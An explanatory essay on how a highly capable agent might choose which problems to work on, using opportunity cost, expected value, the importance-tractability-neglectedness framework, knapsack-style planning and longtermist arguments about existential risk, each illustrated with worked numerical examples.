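# How a highly capable agent should choose which problems to work on, large and small

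## What the question asks, and what makes it hard

Prioritisation is the choice of which problems to work on when there are more of them than anyone can solve. Most writing on the subject is about ordinary choosers, such as a person picking a career or a foundation giving away money. A less familiar version concerns a highly capable agent, one that solves most problems faster or better than anyone else who could take them up. Such an agent could work on a cure for a disease or correct a badly designed tax form, and would probably do either better than the people now working on it, but it still has to choose what to work on first.

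Even a highly capable agent has to choose which problems to work on. The Global Priorities Institute's *Philosophy Research Agenda* (2024), written by philosophers at the University of Oxford, opens by observing that the world has many morally important problems and that no single person or institution could solve them all. So one has to prioritise among the problems and among the ways of tackling each. Another of the institute's agendas states the field's question as what to do with a limited stock of resources if the aim is to do the most good.

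A more capable agent needs less time for each problem, which in one way makes choosing easier. But it can also solve more problems, so it leaves more solvable problems unsolved while it works on something else. For example, a baker who knows no medicine doesn't have to choose between working in a bakery and working in a clinic.

### Three questions inside one

"Which problem matters most?" conflates selection (which problems to take up at all), allocation (how to divide effort among them) and order (what to do first).

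The familiar part of the question is selecting which problems to work on. Someone with ten free hours on a Saturday has a leaking roof, a tax return, a friend who is moving house and a squeaking door, and cannot get through them all. If each job is all-or-nothing, this is what mathematicians call the knapsack problem: given items that each have a weight and a value, find the most valuable set that the bag can hold. Even here, "what matters most" is a poor guide. Suppose one job is worth 10 and takes all ten hours, while two others are worth 6 each and take five hours apiece. Doing the two shorter jobs gives a total of 12, so the best plan leaves out the most valuable job.

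Once the agent has selected its problems, it has to allocate its effort among them. A student with two exams and ten evenings to revise cannot choose the subjects but still has to split the evenings between them. Allocation matters only when part of the work brings part of the benefit, as it does in revision but not in building a bridge, which nobody can cross until it is finished.

Order matters because some jobs have deadlines and some make others possible or easier. A driver going to hospital scrapes the ice off the windscreen before setting out, even though reaching the hospital matters more. Much of the apparent disagreement about small problems disappears once selection is separated from order. One person may say that a great surgeon should not spend her time mending bicycles, and another that she should mend her own before she rides it to work. Both can be right, because the first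 is talking about selection and the second about order.

### The agent and the price of its hours

An agent is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of goals, such as a person, an institution or an AI system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* describes a much broader sense, in which anything that changes something else acts on it, as a river acts on its banks. More often, philosophers reserve the word for beings that act intentionally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) requires an agent to be able to deliberate as well as act. Its examples range from a person choosing a bus over a taxi to a powerful agent considering whether to pursue far-reaching social change. Deliberation matters most for prioritising, because only something that compares options can compare them wrongly. Philosophers have long disputed whether an agent must also have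 beliefs and desires, but the answer matters little here, since a charity's board must choose which grant to make even though it may have no mind of its own.

Capability is the power to solve problems, and an agent is "highly capable" only in comparison with whoever else is available. The best doctor in a village may be average in a teaching hospital. Capability also doesn't imply good judgement about what is worth doing. A brilliant engineer can efficiently pursue foolish priorities.

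The opportunity cost of working on a problem is the value of the best thing the agent gives up to do it. The economist David R. Henderson illustrates the idea with a trip to the cinema. If the next-best plan was to stay at home with a book, the opportunity cost of the film is the money spent plus the pleasure of reading. Only the next-best use of the time counts, because someone who could have read, swum or slept could not have done all three in the same two hours.

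Henderson gives an example in which forgone earnings make up most of the cost. A student pays $4,000 a year in tuition at a college that receives a subsidy of $8,000 for each student, and could have earned $20,000 by working instead. The true cost of the year is $32,000, of which the student bears $24,000, or 75 per cent. Leaving out the forgone earnings would put the student's share at only a third. It is easy to make the same mistake about a capable agent and a small job, by counting the two hours the job takes and leaving out what else the agent could have done with them. The more the agent can do, the more valuable that other work is likely to be.

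### What the next hour adds

Marginal value is the good done by the next unit of effort, not the size of the whole problem. Water keeps people alive, but the tenth glass of the day is worth very little. Similarly, a disease may be terrible, but one more hour of research on it may change almost nothing if ten thousand researchers are already working on it. The Global Priorities Institute describes thinking at the margin as, roughly, asking what changes each of us can make given how things are.

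The idea appears in the theory of money as early as 1738, when the mathematician Daniel Bernoulli argued that each extra coin is worth less to a person the richer they already are. He gave the example of a lottery ticket, priced at 9,000 ducats, with an even chance of paying 20,000 or nothing. The average payout is 10,000, more than the price, yet Bernoulli thought a rich man would be sensible to buy the ticket and a pauper would not. Both face the same prizes and odds, so the difference must lie in what the ducats are worth to each of them.

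Effort can't always be usefully valued one hour at a time, though. When a project yields nothing until it is complete, the early hours add nothing by themselves and the last hour seems to add all the value. It then makes more sense to value the project as a whole, by what finishing it would bring.

### What an uncertain result is worth

Most work might fail. To compare a safe small gain with an unlikely large one, decision theorists use expected value: the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, then summed. For an action A with possible outcomes 1, 2 and so on,

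EV(A) = P(1) × V(1) + P(2) × V(2) + …

where P is the probability of an outcome if the agent does A, and V is how good that outcome is. Many decision theorists write "expected utility" and let the numbers stand for the agent's own preferences. Others, among them the philosopher John Broome, let them stand for how good the outcomes really are. The arithmetic is the same on either reading, but an agent with bad preferences can follow the formula perfectly and do harm.

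The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* calculates expected utility for a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella. The chance of rain is 0.6. Being dry but burdened with the umbrella is worth 5, getting wet 0, and being dry with free hands 10. Taking the umbrella gives 5 whatever the weather. Leaving it gives 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it.

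Now change the values to 4, 2 and 8. The walker still likes free hands best and a soaking least, and the chance of rain is the same. But taking the umbrella gives 4, while leaving it gives 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so the advice reverses. For the same reason, a list of the world's problems ranked by importance is not enough to act on when results are uncertain. The agent also needs to know how much more important one problem is than the next.

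Such numbers can be hard to find. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy casts doubt on the assumption that a rational agent can compare any two options, using the example of whether it is better for two more people to learn to read or for two more people to live to sixty. Many philosophers hold that rationality does not require an answer in every such case. Most decision theorists require only that the agent could fill the gaps in its preferences without contradicting itself. Meeting that requirement does little to help the agent choose, and its time passes whether or not it has an answer.

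Maximising expected value is the orthodox rule, but it has serious critics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), on rivals to the rule, names four problems: values that are infinite or have no upper limit, goods that have no common measure, probabilities that nobody can state exactly, and aversion to risk. An agent that works on everyday problems, such as whether to call a taxi or carry an umbrella, may never face the first of these, but one that works on the survival of humanity may well face all four.

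### Small for each person, or small in total

People call a problem small either because solving it would bring little benefit to each person affected or because it affects few people. A problem is minor only in the first case. A web page that loads ten seconds too slowly is a minor problem, even if a billion people each load it once and together wait more than three hundred years. A disease that kills three people a year affects few people but is not minor. A squeaking door in a house with one occupant is small in both ways.

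Getting from "ten seconds each" to "three hundred years" requires adding across people, which philosophers call aggregation. The seconds are easy to add, but adding what they are worth to the people who lose them requires a common scale, which preferences alone do not supply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two people who both prefer a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. Both also regard Bangkok as exactly as good as a lottery with a three-quarters chance of Cardiff and a one-quarter chance of Amsterdam. Although their preferences are identical, one may be delighted by Cardiff while the other finds it only the least bad of three poor options. An agent with one ticket to Cardiff could not tell from their preferences who would gain more from it.

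Any total across people therefore requires a further assumption about how one person's gain compares with another's. Even with that assumption, a moral question remains, because someone can accept that ten seconds is the same loss for everybody and still believe that no number of such losses outweighs a death.

### Four problems and 2,003 hours

In an invented case that combines these ideas, an agent has 2,003 hours and four problems it could work on. It works on one at a time, and partial work has no value.

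| Problem | Units of value at stake | Hours needed | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) A possible catastrophe | 10,000,000 | 1,000 | The work lowers the probability of the catastrophe by 1 in 10,000; it is useless if the agent finishes after hour 1,500 |
| (b) A disease | 5,000 | 2,000 | None |
| (c) A faulty public form that annoys a million people | 20 | 2 | None |
| (d) A puzzle | 1 | 1 | Solving it halves the hours that the disease needs |

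As listed, the four problems total 3,003 hours, so it seems something has to be dropped. Allocating hours is simple here, because work on a problem does no good unless the problem gets all the hours it needs. The difficulty is in choosing which problems to work on and in what order.

The form is the minor problem in the strict sense. Its 20 units, spread over a million people, come to 0.00002 of a unit each. If a unit were a year of a person's time, that would be about ten minutes each, roughly the time a bad form wastes. The puzzle is worth even less in total, but it is the only one of the four whose solution changes how much work another takes. The catastrophe has by far the most at stake, but each attempt at it has the smallest effect.

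Whoever fills in such a table has to assume a great deal. They have to estimate how much 1,000 hours of work would lower the risk, here by exactly 1 in 10,000, and put a catastrophe and a million small annoyances on one scale. They also have to assign the puzzle a value. Here it is 1, but nobody has said who chose that number or whether the million people with the form would have agreed.

### Five answers and three disputes

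One answer is to work on whichever problem would gain most from the next hour of effort, whatever its size. Another is to put the largest risks first, above all existential risks, which threaten human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. A third view is that an agent with enough power should neglect no problem and only has to decide what order to take them in. Others think the agent should leave minor problems to people who give up less by solving them, even where the agent would do the job better. And some think it should begin with small problems, where mistakes do little harm and the lessons may improve its later choices.

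The choice among these answers depends partly on aggregation, or whether many small harms can ever outweigh a large one. It also depends on whether anyone can trust estimates for the largest problems, which often combine enormous stakes with tiny probabilities and little evidence. The remaining dispute is over who should set the ranking. The Global Priorities Institute raises a version of this question for advanced AI, asking whether people could let an AI system decide which values it should have.

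## Rank problems by the value of the next hour of work

The basic case for ranking problems by what the next hour of work would add is that moving hours to where they do more good raises the total. Suppose an agent is working on a large problem where each hour does 3 units of good, while an hour on a smaller problem would do 5. Moving one hour to the smaller problem raises the total by 2. The agent can keep moving hours until no move helps, without needing to know which problem is larger.

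Size still matters in so far as it affects what an hour of work achieves. *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, a guide from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, uses ageing as an example. Ageing causes almost two-thirds of the world's ill health, and very few institutes study how to prevent it. But many scientists believe it is very hard to prevent, so an extra year of work might achieve little. Mass immunisation of children works extremely well, but governments and large foundations already pay for it, so it is unlikely to be the best choice for a new donor.

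### The three-factor formula

Nobody can observe in advance what the next hour on a problem will achieve. 80,000 Hours therefore splits the quantity into three factors that may be easier to estimate:

- Importance = good done / % of the problem solved
- Tractability = % of the problem solved / % increase in resources
- Neglectedness = % increase in resources / extra hour

80,000 Hours calls the first two factors "scale" and "solvability", and counts extra people or dollars as well as hours. When the agent multiplies the three factors, "% of the problem solved" and "% increase in resources" cancel, because each appears once as a numerator and once as a denominator. The result is the good done per extra hour.

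Suppose each 1 per cent of a problem solved is worth 10,000 units, and 1 per cent more resources would solve 0.2 per cent of it. If people already put in 50,000 hours a year, one more hour is an increase of 0.002 per cent. That hour is worth 10,000 × 0.2 × 0.002 = 4 units.

Calculus makes the structure plainer. Let V be the value of solving the whole problem, and p(R) the fraction solved once R hours have gone into it. Plotted against R, p is the problem's progress curve, and one more hour adds

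V × p′(R),

which is importance times the slope of the curve at the current level of effort. To recover the three factors, multiply and divide by R:

V × [R × p′(R)] × 1/R.

The bracketed term is tractability and 1/R is neglectedness. The R in tractability cancels the R in neglectedness, which matters for the objections below.

The formula grew out of a practical problem in philanthropy, how to choose which causes to fund. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity recommender GiveWell, reported in *GiveWell Labs Update and Priority Causes* (2012) that GiveWell Labs, its experimental branch, had spent months choosing causes strategically before going deeply into any of them. He developed the three criteria around 2013, according to *ITN framework*, an entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do the most good they can. GiveWell Labs later became Open Philanthropy and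 then Coefficient Giving, which still uses the same criteria, as its *Abundance & Growth* shows. Coefficient Giving's *Strategic Cause Selection* (2025) points out that donors more often start from what they know, for example by funding cancer research after a relative's diagnosis.

In late 2014, Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed the version whose units cancel. 80,000 Hours adopted it and, in 2017, replaced a qualitative score for tractability with an estimate of how much of the problem doubling resources would solve.

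The world spends over a thousand times as much on global health (about $300 billion a year) as on tackling factory farming (under $100 million). Because problems differ so much, 80,000 Hours scores each factor on a logarithmic scale, where two more points mean ten times more. On the scale for importance, curing cancer scores 12 and sparing American teachers five minutes of red tape a day scores 6, so curing cancer would do a thousand times as much good.

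The other two factors can reverse that. Suppose, with invented figures, that cancer already receives $100 billion a year, which scores 0 for neglectedness, and the red tape receives $1 million, which scores 10. Doubling the effort would solve a tenth of either problem, which scores 6. Cancer then totals 18 and the red tape 22, so the next dollar does a hundred times as much good if spent on the red tape. 80,000 Hours is reasonably confident in a lead of four points, but it doesn't believe the largest gaps its scores produce, because an error in the estimates could easily account for them.

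### The four problems by value per hour

We can now rank the four problems from the earlier table, counting the catastrophe at its expected value of 10,000,000 × 1/10,000 = 1,000 units.

| Problem | Expected units | Hours | Units per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty public form | 20 | 2 | 10 |
| Disease | 5,000 | 2,000 | 2.5 |
| Possible catastrophe | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 |
| Puzzle | 1 | 1 | 1 |

An agent with 2,003 hours completes the form and then the work on the disease. The remaining hour is too short for the catastrophe but enough for the puzzle, so the agent does the puzzle too, for a total of 20 + 5,000 + 1 = 5,021 units.

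So a minor problem comes first, ahead of a disease worth 250 times as much, because one correction helps everybody who fills in the form. If the agent had to spend even a minute with each of the million people instead, the same 20 units would take more than 16,000 hours and the problem would drop to the bottom of the list. Minor problems rank high when the time needed to solve them doesn't grow with the number of people they affect, as with a form, a web page or a confusing road sign.

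Although the form ranks first, it takes only two of the 2,003 hours and supplies 0.4 per cent of the total value. An agent that ranks by value per hour may do many small jobs early and still spend nearly all its time on large ones.

The order is only as reliable as the numbers in the table. If the work lowered the probability of the catastrophe by 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, the catastrophe would tie with the form. The ratio also leaves out deadlines and the fact that solving the puzzle would halve the work on the disease.

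### Does it matter how much others have done?

The usual reason for preferring neglected problems is that people take the best opportunities first, so later effort achieves less. Where that isn't true, neglect is no reason to prefer a problem. If every dose of a vaccine protects one child and costs the same to deliver, the progress curve is a straight line and the millionth dose does as much good as the first. In the formula, 1/R falls as the work goes on, but R × p′(R) rises by the same factor. If returns increase, as they might for a campaign that achieves nothing until it has a majority, the agent should prefer a problem that others have already started on.

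80,000 Hours replies that diminishing returns are the norm for whole problems and are most likely logarithmic, so each doubling of effort solves the same share of the problem. Then R × p′(R) is constant, and the value of the next hour is inversely proportional to the effort so far. The three factors separate neatly in this case. For other cases, according to the EA Forum's entry, Will MacAskill, Teruji Thomas and Aron Vallinder have replaced neglectedness with "leverage", which describes how existing work on a problem raises or lowers the value of further work.

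Diminishing returns may require a highly capable agent to split its time between fields, because its own effort may be large compared with everybody else's. If two fields have each had 100 hours of work, and the next hour is worth 900/R in the first and 300/R in the second, where R is the hours already worked in that field, then the next hour is worth 9 units in the first and 3 in the second. An agent with ten hours should spend them all in the first field. An agent with 600 hours should spend the first 200 there, which brings that field's total to 300 hours and lowers the value of its next hour to 3. It should then split the remaining 400, with three hours in the first field for every one in the second. It will have spent 500 hours in the first field and 100 in the second, and the next hour will be worth 1.5 in both. 80,000 Hours makes the same point about people, saying that an individual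 can focus on one or two areas but a large group should probably spread out.

The way a problem's boundaries are drawn can also distort its rank. Suppose a council has spent millions on potholes but nothing on the one outside number 12. If all potholes are equally bad and cost the same to fill, an hour on that one is worth the same as an hour on any other. But someone who divides its importance by the resources already spent on it is dividing by zero, and would conclude that it is the most urgent problem in the world. This calculation uses only two of the three factors. The full formula, V × p′(R), gives a finite value even when R is zero, but it still allows a milder distortion. 80,000 Hours observes that malaria will look more pressing than global health because it is an especially promising part of global health. Someone with a motive could therefore redraw a problem to improve its rank.

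### Problems that need a minimum of effort

Ranking problems by the value of the next hour is harder when partial work achieves nothing. Cotton-Barratt offers a way round this in an essay on prioritising research. He supposes that each problem takes a threshold amount of work to solve, and that anything less achieves nothing. If an agent knew the threshold, the early hours would be worthless by themselves. But for a question such as how to build an economical fusion reactor, nobody knows the threshold even to the nearest power of ten. Any hour might be the one that crosses it, so each hour has some expected value, and expected progress rises smoothly even though actual progress comes all at once.

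Take a problem that needs somewhere between 100 and 1,000,000 hours, and spread the probability evenly over the powers of ten. On his model the chance of success by hour z is

ln(z/100) / ln(1,000,000/100),

where ln is the natural logarithm. That is a quarter by hour 1,000 and a half by hour 10,000. The 900 hours after the first hundred bring as much chance of success as the last 900,000. Ignorance about difficulty is therefore enough to produce logarithmic returns, even for a problem with no partial solutions.

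The reply fails to the extent that the agent knows how hard the problem is. If a project includes 1,000 hours of routine work, the agent shouldn't expect a breakthrough in hour 50. A highly capable agent may be unusually good at predicting how long its own work will take, in which case it should divide the value of the whole project by the total hours, as the table does for the disease.

### Are three factors better than one estimate?

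Because the units cancel, anyone who knows all three factors already knows the value of the next hour, so some critics conclude that the formula adds nothing. An agent that can estimate that value directly should do so, because it then doesn't need to measure the whole problem or count who else is working on it.

80,000 Hours partly agrees. It considers direct comparison sensible where trials show how much health a treatment buys per dollar, but recommends the three factors for political campaigns, original research and fields where nobody has studied what works. Tractability is the hardest of the three to estimate in those fields, though, and guessing what doubling the effort would achieve doesn't look much easier than guessing what another hour would achieve.

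The best evidence that splitting the estimate helps comes from Cotton-Barratt's *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty* (2014). He was trying to value research of unknown difficulty, and he arrived at a product of three terms that matched the existing framework without trying to reproduce it. In his model, tractability is p / ln(y/z), where z is the spending so far and p is the probability that somebody solves the problem by the time spending reaches y. The logarithm limits the error that a bad guess about difficulty can cause.

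His example is nuclear fusion. He assumes $5 billion of spending a year, a benefit of $1,000 billion a year, and an even chance of success by the time total spending is 100 times what it is now. Each extra dollar is then worth

(0.5 × 1,000) / (5 × ln 100) ≈ $22.

If his guess had been 10,000 times instead of 100 times, the answer would have fallen only by half, to about $11, because it depends on the logarithm of the guess. The answer would be low for a project that may be impossible, such as a perpetual motion machine, because p is close to zero.

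This is a reasonable defence of the formula, which only needs to help with estimation. An agent that could estimate the value of its next hour directly would not need the three factors, but it would still rank problems by that value.

### When the best ratio is the wrong choice

The argument from moving hours depends on an hour taken from one problem doing some good on another, which it might not if jobs are all-or-nothing. Suppose there is no puzzle and the agent has 2,000 hours instead of 2,003. It does the form first because the form has the best ratio. That leaves 1,998 hours, but curing the disease takes 2,000, so the agent works on the catastrophe and finishes with 20 + 1,000 = 1,020 units. If it had skipped the form and cured the disease, it would have had 5,000.

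As in the knapsack problem, taking one job means giving up others that could have fit in the same time, and a ratio calculated for each job separately doesn't account for them.

A small change to the rule guarantees the agent at least half the value of the best possible plan, provided each job would fit in the available hours on its own. The agent takes jobs in order of ratio until it reaches one that doesn't fit, then chooses either the jobs already taken or that one job, whichever is worth more. Together, these jobs would more than fill the available hours at the best ratios on offer, so no plan can be worth more than their combined value. The option the agent chooses is worth at least half of that. In the example, the agent would compare the form, worth 20, with the disease, worth 5,000, and cure the disease.

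By the same reasoning, ranking by ratio never loses more than the value of the first job that didn't fit. If that job takes two hours out of 2,000, the loss is at most a thousandth of the best total. The ranking therefore works well for an agent with many short jobs, but it can lose a lot of value when there are a few very long ones. Working faster reduces this risk because each job takes less time.

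Alternatively, the agent could compare every possible set of jobs. Four jobs make only 16 sets, but sixty make more than a billion billion, and a machine that checked a billion sets a second would need over 36 years. If the hours are whole numbers and the values add up, the agent can instead work out the highest total value for each number of hours up to 2,000, first with one job to choose from, then with two, and so on. For sixty jobs, this takes about 120,000 steps. But sometimes the values don't add up, because the value of solving one problem depends on which others the agent solves.

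### Judging problems in separate groups

In *Computationally Tractable Choice* (2021), the economist Modibo Camara proves a general result about agents with many decisions to make and limited time to compute. The agent in the model maximises expected utility, but its choices must be "tractable" in the computational sense. This means that an algorithm can make them in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the description of the options. The limit is loose enough to allow even methods that are far too slow to use.

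The consequences are surprisingly strict. Camara first takes the case where the decisions are interchangeable, as an investor may not care which of two assets a given income comes from. An agent that meets both requirements must then have a utility function that is a plain sum, with one term for each decision:

u(x) = f(x₁) + f(x₂) + … + f(xₙ).

It makes each decision as if the others did not exist, which economists call narrow choice bracketing. The proof assumes that P ≠ NP, a widely held conjecture that certain problems have no fast general solution.

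Without the assumption that decisions are interchangeable, and with a stronger conjecture about hard problems, some dependence between decisions is possible, but it must be sparse. Camara's example is a consumer choosing where to live and whether to buy sunscreen and a winter coat. Both purchases depend on where she lives but not on each other, so she can decide on each one separately for every place, then choose the place.

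Even a highly capable agent would face these limits. In *Tractable Choice*, Camara's limits concern how the work grows as the number of decisions increases, and he says they hold even for "an expert aided by a supercomputer". He answers the objection that people are not computers by arguing that anyone who could make the choices his limits rule out could also quickly solve problems that computer scientists believe to be fundamentally hard.

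An agent that adds up the good it does loses nothing by valuing problems one at a time, because its utility is already a sum. But it still has to fit them into its hours, and Camara's central results concern decisions where one choice doesn't restrict the next. He notes that adding constraints such as budgets can only make choosing harder. So his theorem supports assessing problems separately, but doesn't show that taking the problem with the best ratio first is the best plan.

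An investor who cares about her total income, however, has a utility function of the required kind only if she is indifferent to risk. Similarly, an agent that is cautious about the total good it does, or that values a second cure less once it has the first, may be unable to find the best plan in general. Camara shows that for many such goals, an agent with limited computation can't guarantee any fixed share of the best result, however small, if it insists on behaving like a maximiser of some utility function. Other methods guarantee at least half of the best result, but their choices don't fit any utility function. The agent may therefore do better by its own standards with a good rule of thumb than with perfect consistency.

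An agent can still plan well for one short list, because Camara's limits apply to a method that has to work for every list the agent might meet. It can just compare the plans when it has four problems, but with thousands it should probably group the problems that affect each other, plan within each group, and then compare the groups by what they yield per hour. The puzzle and the disease belong in one group, while the agent can assess the form separately.

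## Put the largest risks first

Ranked by value per hour, the possible catastrophe tied for last among the four problems, at 1 unit an hour. But that depends on there being only 10 million units at stake. Suppose there are 10 billion, and 1,000 hours of work still lower the probability of the catastrophe by 1 in 10,000. The work is now worth

10,000,000,000 × 1/10,000 = 1,000,000 units,

or 1,000 units an hour, a hundred times as much as the form. If further hours kept lowering the risk at the same rate, an agent that spent two hours on the form would give up 2,000 units to gain 20.

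Someone can put the largest risks first and still rank problems by how much good the next hour of work on each would do. The case for putting those risks first depends mostly on how much would be lost in a catastrophe. If the catastrophe ended humanity, the loss would include everyone who would otherwise have lived later, and there could be a great many of them.

### Why safety matters more than speed

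The best-known version of the argument starts with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003), which estimates how many potential lives humanity loses by delaying settlement of the Virgo Supercluster, the region of galaxies that includes our own. The supercluster contains about 10¹³ stars. If each could support 10¹⁰ people, humanity loses more than 10¹³ potential lives for every second of delay. If computers could run human minds, the loss would be roughly 10²⁹ lives a second, based on Bostrom's assumptions that one star could power 10⁴² operations a second and that a brain needs at most about 10¹⁷.

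Bostrom concludes that a utilitarian, who wants the greatest total well-being, should focus on making technology safe rather than on speeding it up. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay that people could cause or prevent would last years or decades. If the usable future is a billion years long, a delay of 10 million years loses 1 per cent of it, the same expected loss as one extra percentage point of existential risk. Bostrom therefore writes that reducing this risk should be utilitarians' "priority number one, two, three and four".

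The EA Forum's *Astronomical waste* entry points out that Bostrom used the term for the loss from expanding into space late, but later writers usually use it for the loss from never expanding or from expanding badly.

The argument works on any view, utilitarian or not, that adds up a significant part of what is good across people and doesn't heavily discount the future. It is weaker if the only people who matter are those who exist now or will exist anyway. On that view, Bostrom calculates, each of the six billion people then alive would lose about 40 years of life to sudden extinction. He places this loss in the same range as poverty, hunger and disease, so the agent would have to work out where it could contribute most. But if people alive today have even a 1 per cent chance of surviving to enjoy a settled galaxy, he adds, they have an enormous amount to lose and a reason to want speed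 as well as safety.

Bostrom gives existential risks the same priority in a rule of thumb he calls maxipok, which he introduced in 2002 and restated in 2013. Under this rule, an agent acting for the impartial good should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. Greaves and Tarsney (2023), in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, observe that he argued for this priority in 2013 without considering any figures for what work on existential risks achieves. This is a real gap, because an agent can know that a loss would be enormous without knowing how much its next hour of work would do to prevent it.

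### How many lives does $100 save?

In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) try to fill the gap. Strong longtermism holds that the most important effects of our actions today are those on the far future, say more than 100 years from now. More precisely, they claim that in the most important decisions people face today, every option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, and that most of its benefits come then. They don't claim that the benefits available in the near future are small.

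"The Case for Strong Longtermism" estimates the number of future lives by multiplying how many centuries civilisation might last by how many people might live in each. If humanity stays on Earth and lasts about as long as a typical mammal species, there will be 10¹⁰ lives in each of 10⁴ centuries, or 10¹⁴ in total. Settling the Solar System would bring the total to 10²⁷, and settling the Milky Way to 10³⁶. The biggest scenario tends to account for most of the expected number of lives, since even a 0.01 per cent chance of settling the Milky Way adds 10³² expected lives.

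Greaves and MacAskill think any reasonable estimate of the expected number of future lives is at least 10²⁴, but they repeat their calculations with 10¹⁸ and 10¹⁴ for readers who distrust the more speculative scenarios. In his *Summary* of their paper, Elliott Thornley gets the smallest number without assuming any space travel. A 0.1 per cent chance that humanity lasts a billion years, with ten billion lives in each century, gives 0.001 × 10⁷ × 10¹⁰ = 10¹⁴.

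The comparison is insecticide-treated bednets, which prevent malaria and save a life for around $4,000. The other three rows show how many lives, or the equivalent in value, $100 is expected to add to the far future.

| Use of $100 | If 10²⁴ future lives | If 10¹⁸ | If 10¹⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Preparing for pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
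| Making advanced AI safe | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |
| Bednets (near-future lives) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

For the AI row, Greaves and MacAskill assume at least a 0.1 per cent chance that AI causes a catastrophe as bad as extinction this century, and that $1 billion of well-chosen spending would remove 1 per cent of that risk. The spending therefore lowers the chance of catastrophe by at least 0.001 percentage points, or 1 in 100,000. With 10¹⁴ lives at stake, that saves at least 10⁹ lives in expectation, or 100 for every $100 spent.

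With the largest estimate of the future's size, asteroid detection, pandemic preparation and AI safety all beat bednets by a huge margin. With the smallest, only AI safety does, while bednets beat asteroid detection easily and pandemic preparation narrowly. But Greaves and MacAskill say no hard quantitative evidence exists for the AI figures, which they base on surveys of experts and their own judgement. A reader who uses the smallest estimate therefore has to rely on those figures to put any of these risks ahead of bednets. Whether anyone should act on such estimates, given the tiny probabilities and unforeseeable side effects involved, is a separate dispute.

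The figures also apply only to the next $100 spent. Greaves and MacAskill aren't sure their view would still hold if the world already spent a tenth of its income on the best work of this kind. So returns could eventually diminish enough that an agent should go back to ordinary problems.

Most actions have effects that fade or become impossible to predict. Some could avoid this by changing the probability that the world soon settles into a better rather than a worse "persistent state", Greaves and MacAskill's term for a state the world can be expected to stay in for an extremely long time once it gets there. Extinction is the clearest example. Another is rule by a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than humans in almost every field, because such a system could copy itself and keep the same goals indefinitely.

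### What if every century is as dangerous as this one?

In *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023), the philosopher David Thorstad questions whether preventing extinction this century would secure such a long future, because humanity would still have to survive the centuries that follow.

Suppose each century that humanity survives is worth v, and each carries the same probability r of an existential catastrophe. Getting through this century then has an expected value of

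v + v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + … = v/r.

An agent that cuts this century's risk by a fraction f lowers it from r to (1 − f)r, which raises the chance of getting through by f × r. The gain is therefore

f × r × v/r = f × v.

Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth a tenth of a century, and removing it completely is worth one century, which is a lot but not astronomical.

Surprisingly, r drops out, because a more dangerous world has more risk to remove but less future to save, and the two effects cancel exactly. So believing that the danger is extremely high isn't enough to show that reducing it is extremely valuable.

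Assuming that later centuries are worth more doesn't restore the astronomical numbers. If the first century is worth v, the second 2v, the third 3v and so on, the gain rises to f × v/r. With f = 0.1 and r = 0.2, the gain is half the first century's value instead of a tenth.

The usual reply is that we live in a "time of perils", in which risk is high now but will be low later. Suppose the risk is r this century and s in every later one. The gain becomes f × r × v/s. With f = 0.1, r = 0.2 and s = 0.0001, it is

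0.1 × 0.2 × v/0.0001 = 200v,

or 2,000 times as much as when the risk stays at 0.2.

However, the gain depends heavily on how far the risk falls and how soon. If the risk falls only to 1 per cent a century, the gain is 2v. If it falls to 0.01 per cent, but only after ten more centuries as dangerous as this one, the gain is about 22v. If that takes thirty centuries instead of ten, the gain is about a third of v.

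Suppose a century is worth 10 million units and the agent's 1,000 hours lower this century's risk by 1 in 10,000. The work then yields 1/s units an hour, where s is the risk in each later century. If s is 0.2, the work yields 5 units an hour, half as much as the form. If s is 0.1, the two tie. The work yields the 1,000 units an hour that made it look overwhelming only if s is as low as 0.001.

So the reply has to show that risk will fall by a large factor within a few centuries and then stay low for thousands more, not just that it is unusually high today. Greaves and Tarsney trace the idea of a time of perils to the astronomer Carl Sagan and note that people dispute whether we are living in one. They also discuss Leopold Aschenbrenner's argument that faster economic growth would end the dangerous period sooner. They find it inconclusive, because growth might also bring advanced AI before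 the people who control it have good enough values.

Even the most cautious estimate in Greaves and MacAskill's table, 10¹⁴ lives, is based on 10,000 centuries of survival, which requires an average risk of about 1 in 10,000 a century. If the risk stayed at 1 in 5 a century, surviving this century would bring only about five more centuries, or 50 billion lives, in expectation. On their other assumptions, $100 spent on AI safety would then save about 0.05 lives. That is still twice as many as $100 spent on bednets would save, so Thorstad's model doesn't show that such work is a poor choice, but the advantage is too small to justify an agent ignoring everything else.

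### Does everything depend on avoiding catastrophe?

An agent could accept that the far future matters most and still reject maxipok, as MacAskill and Assadi do in *Against Maxipok* (2026). A longer paper, *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), develops the argument in detail. Its central example is a choice about whether to create a strong world government when terrorists could soon have biological weapons capable of killing everyone. The government would lower the risk of extinction this century from 1 per cent to zero, but it would also make society permanently more authoritarian and reduce the value of the future by 5 per cent.

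Let P be the probability of avoiding an existential catastrophe and K the average value of the future if we do. For an action x, compared with doing nothing (b), the total gain is

(Pₓ − P_b) × K_b + Pₓ × (Kₓ − K_b).

The first term is the gain from changing the risk, and the second is the gain from changing what survivors get. If the future without the government is worth 1, the sum is 0.01 × 1 + 1 × (−0.05) = −0.04. An agent following Maxipok would consider only the first term and choose the government, although the government makes the future worse in expectation.

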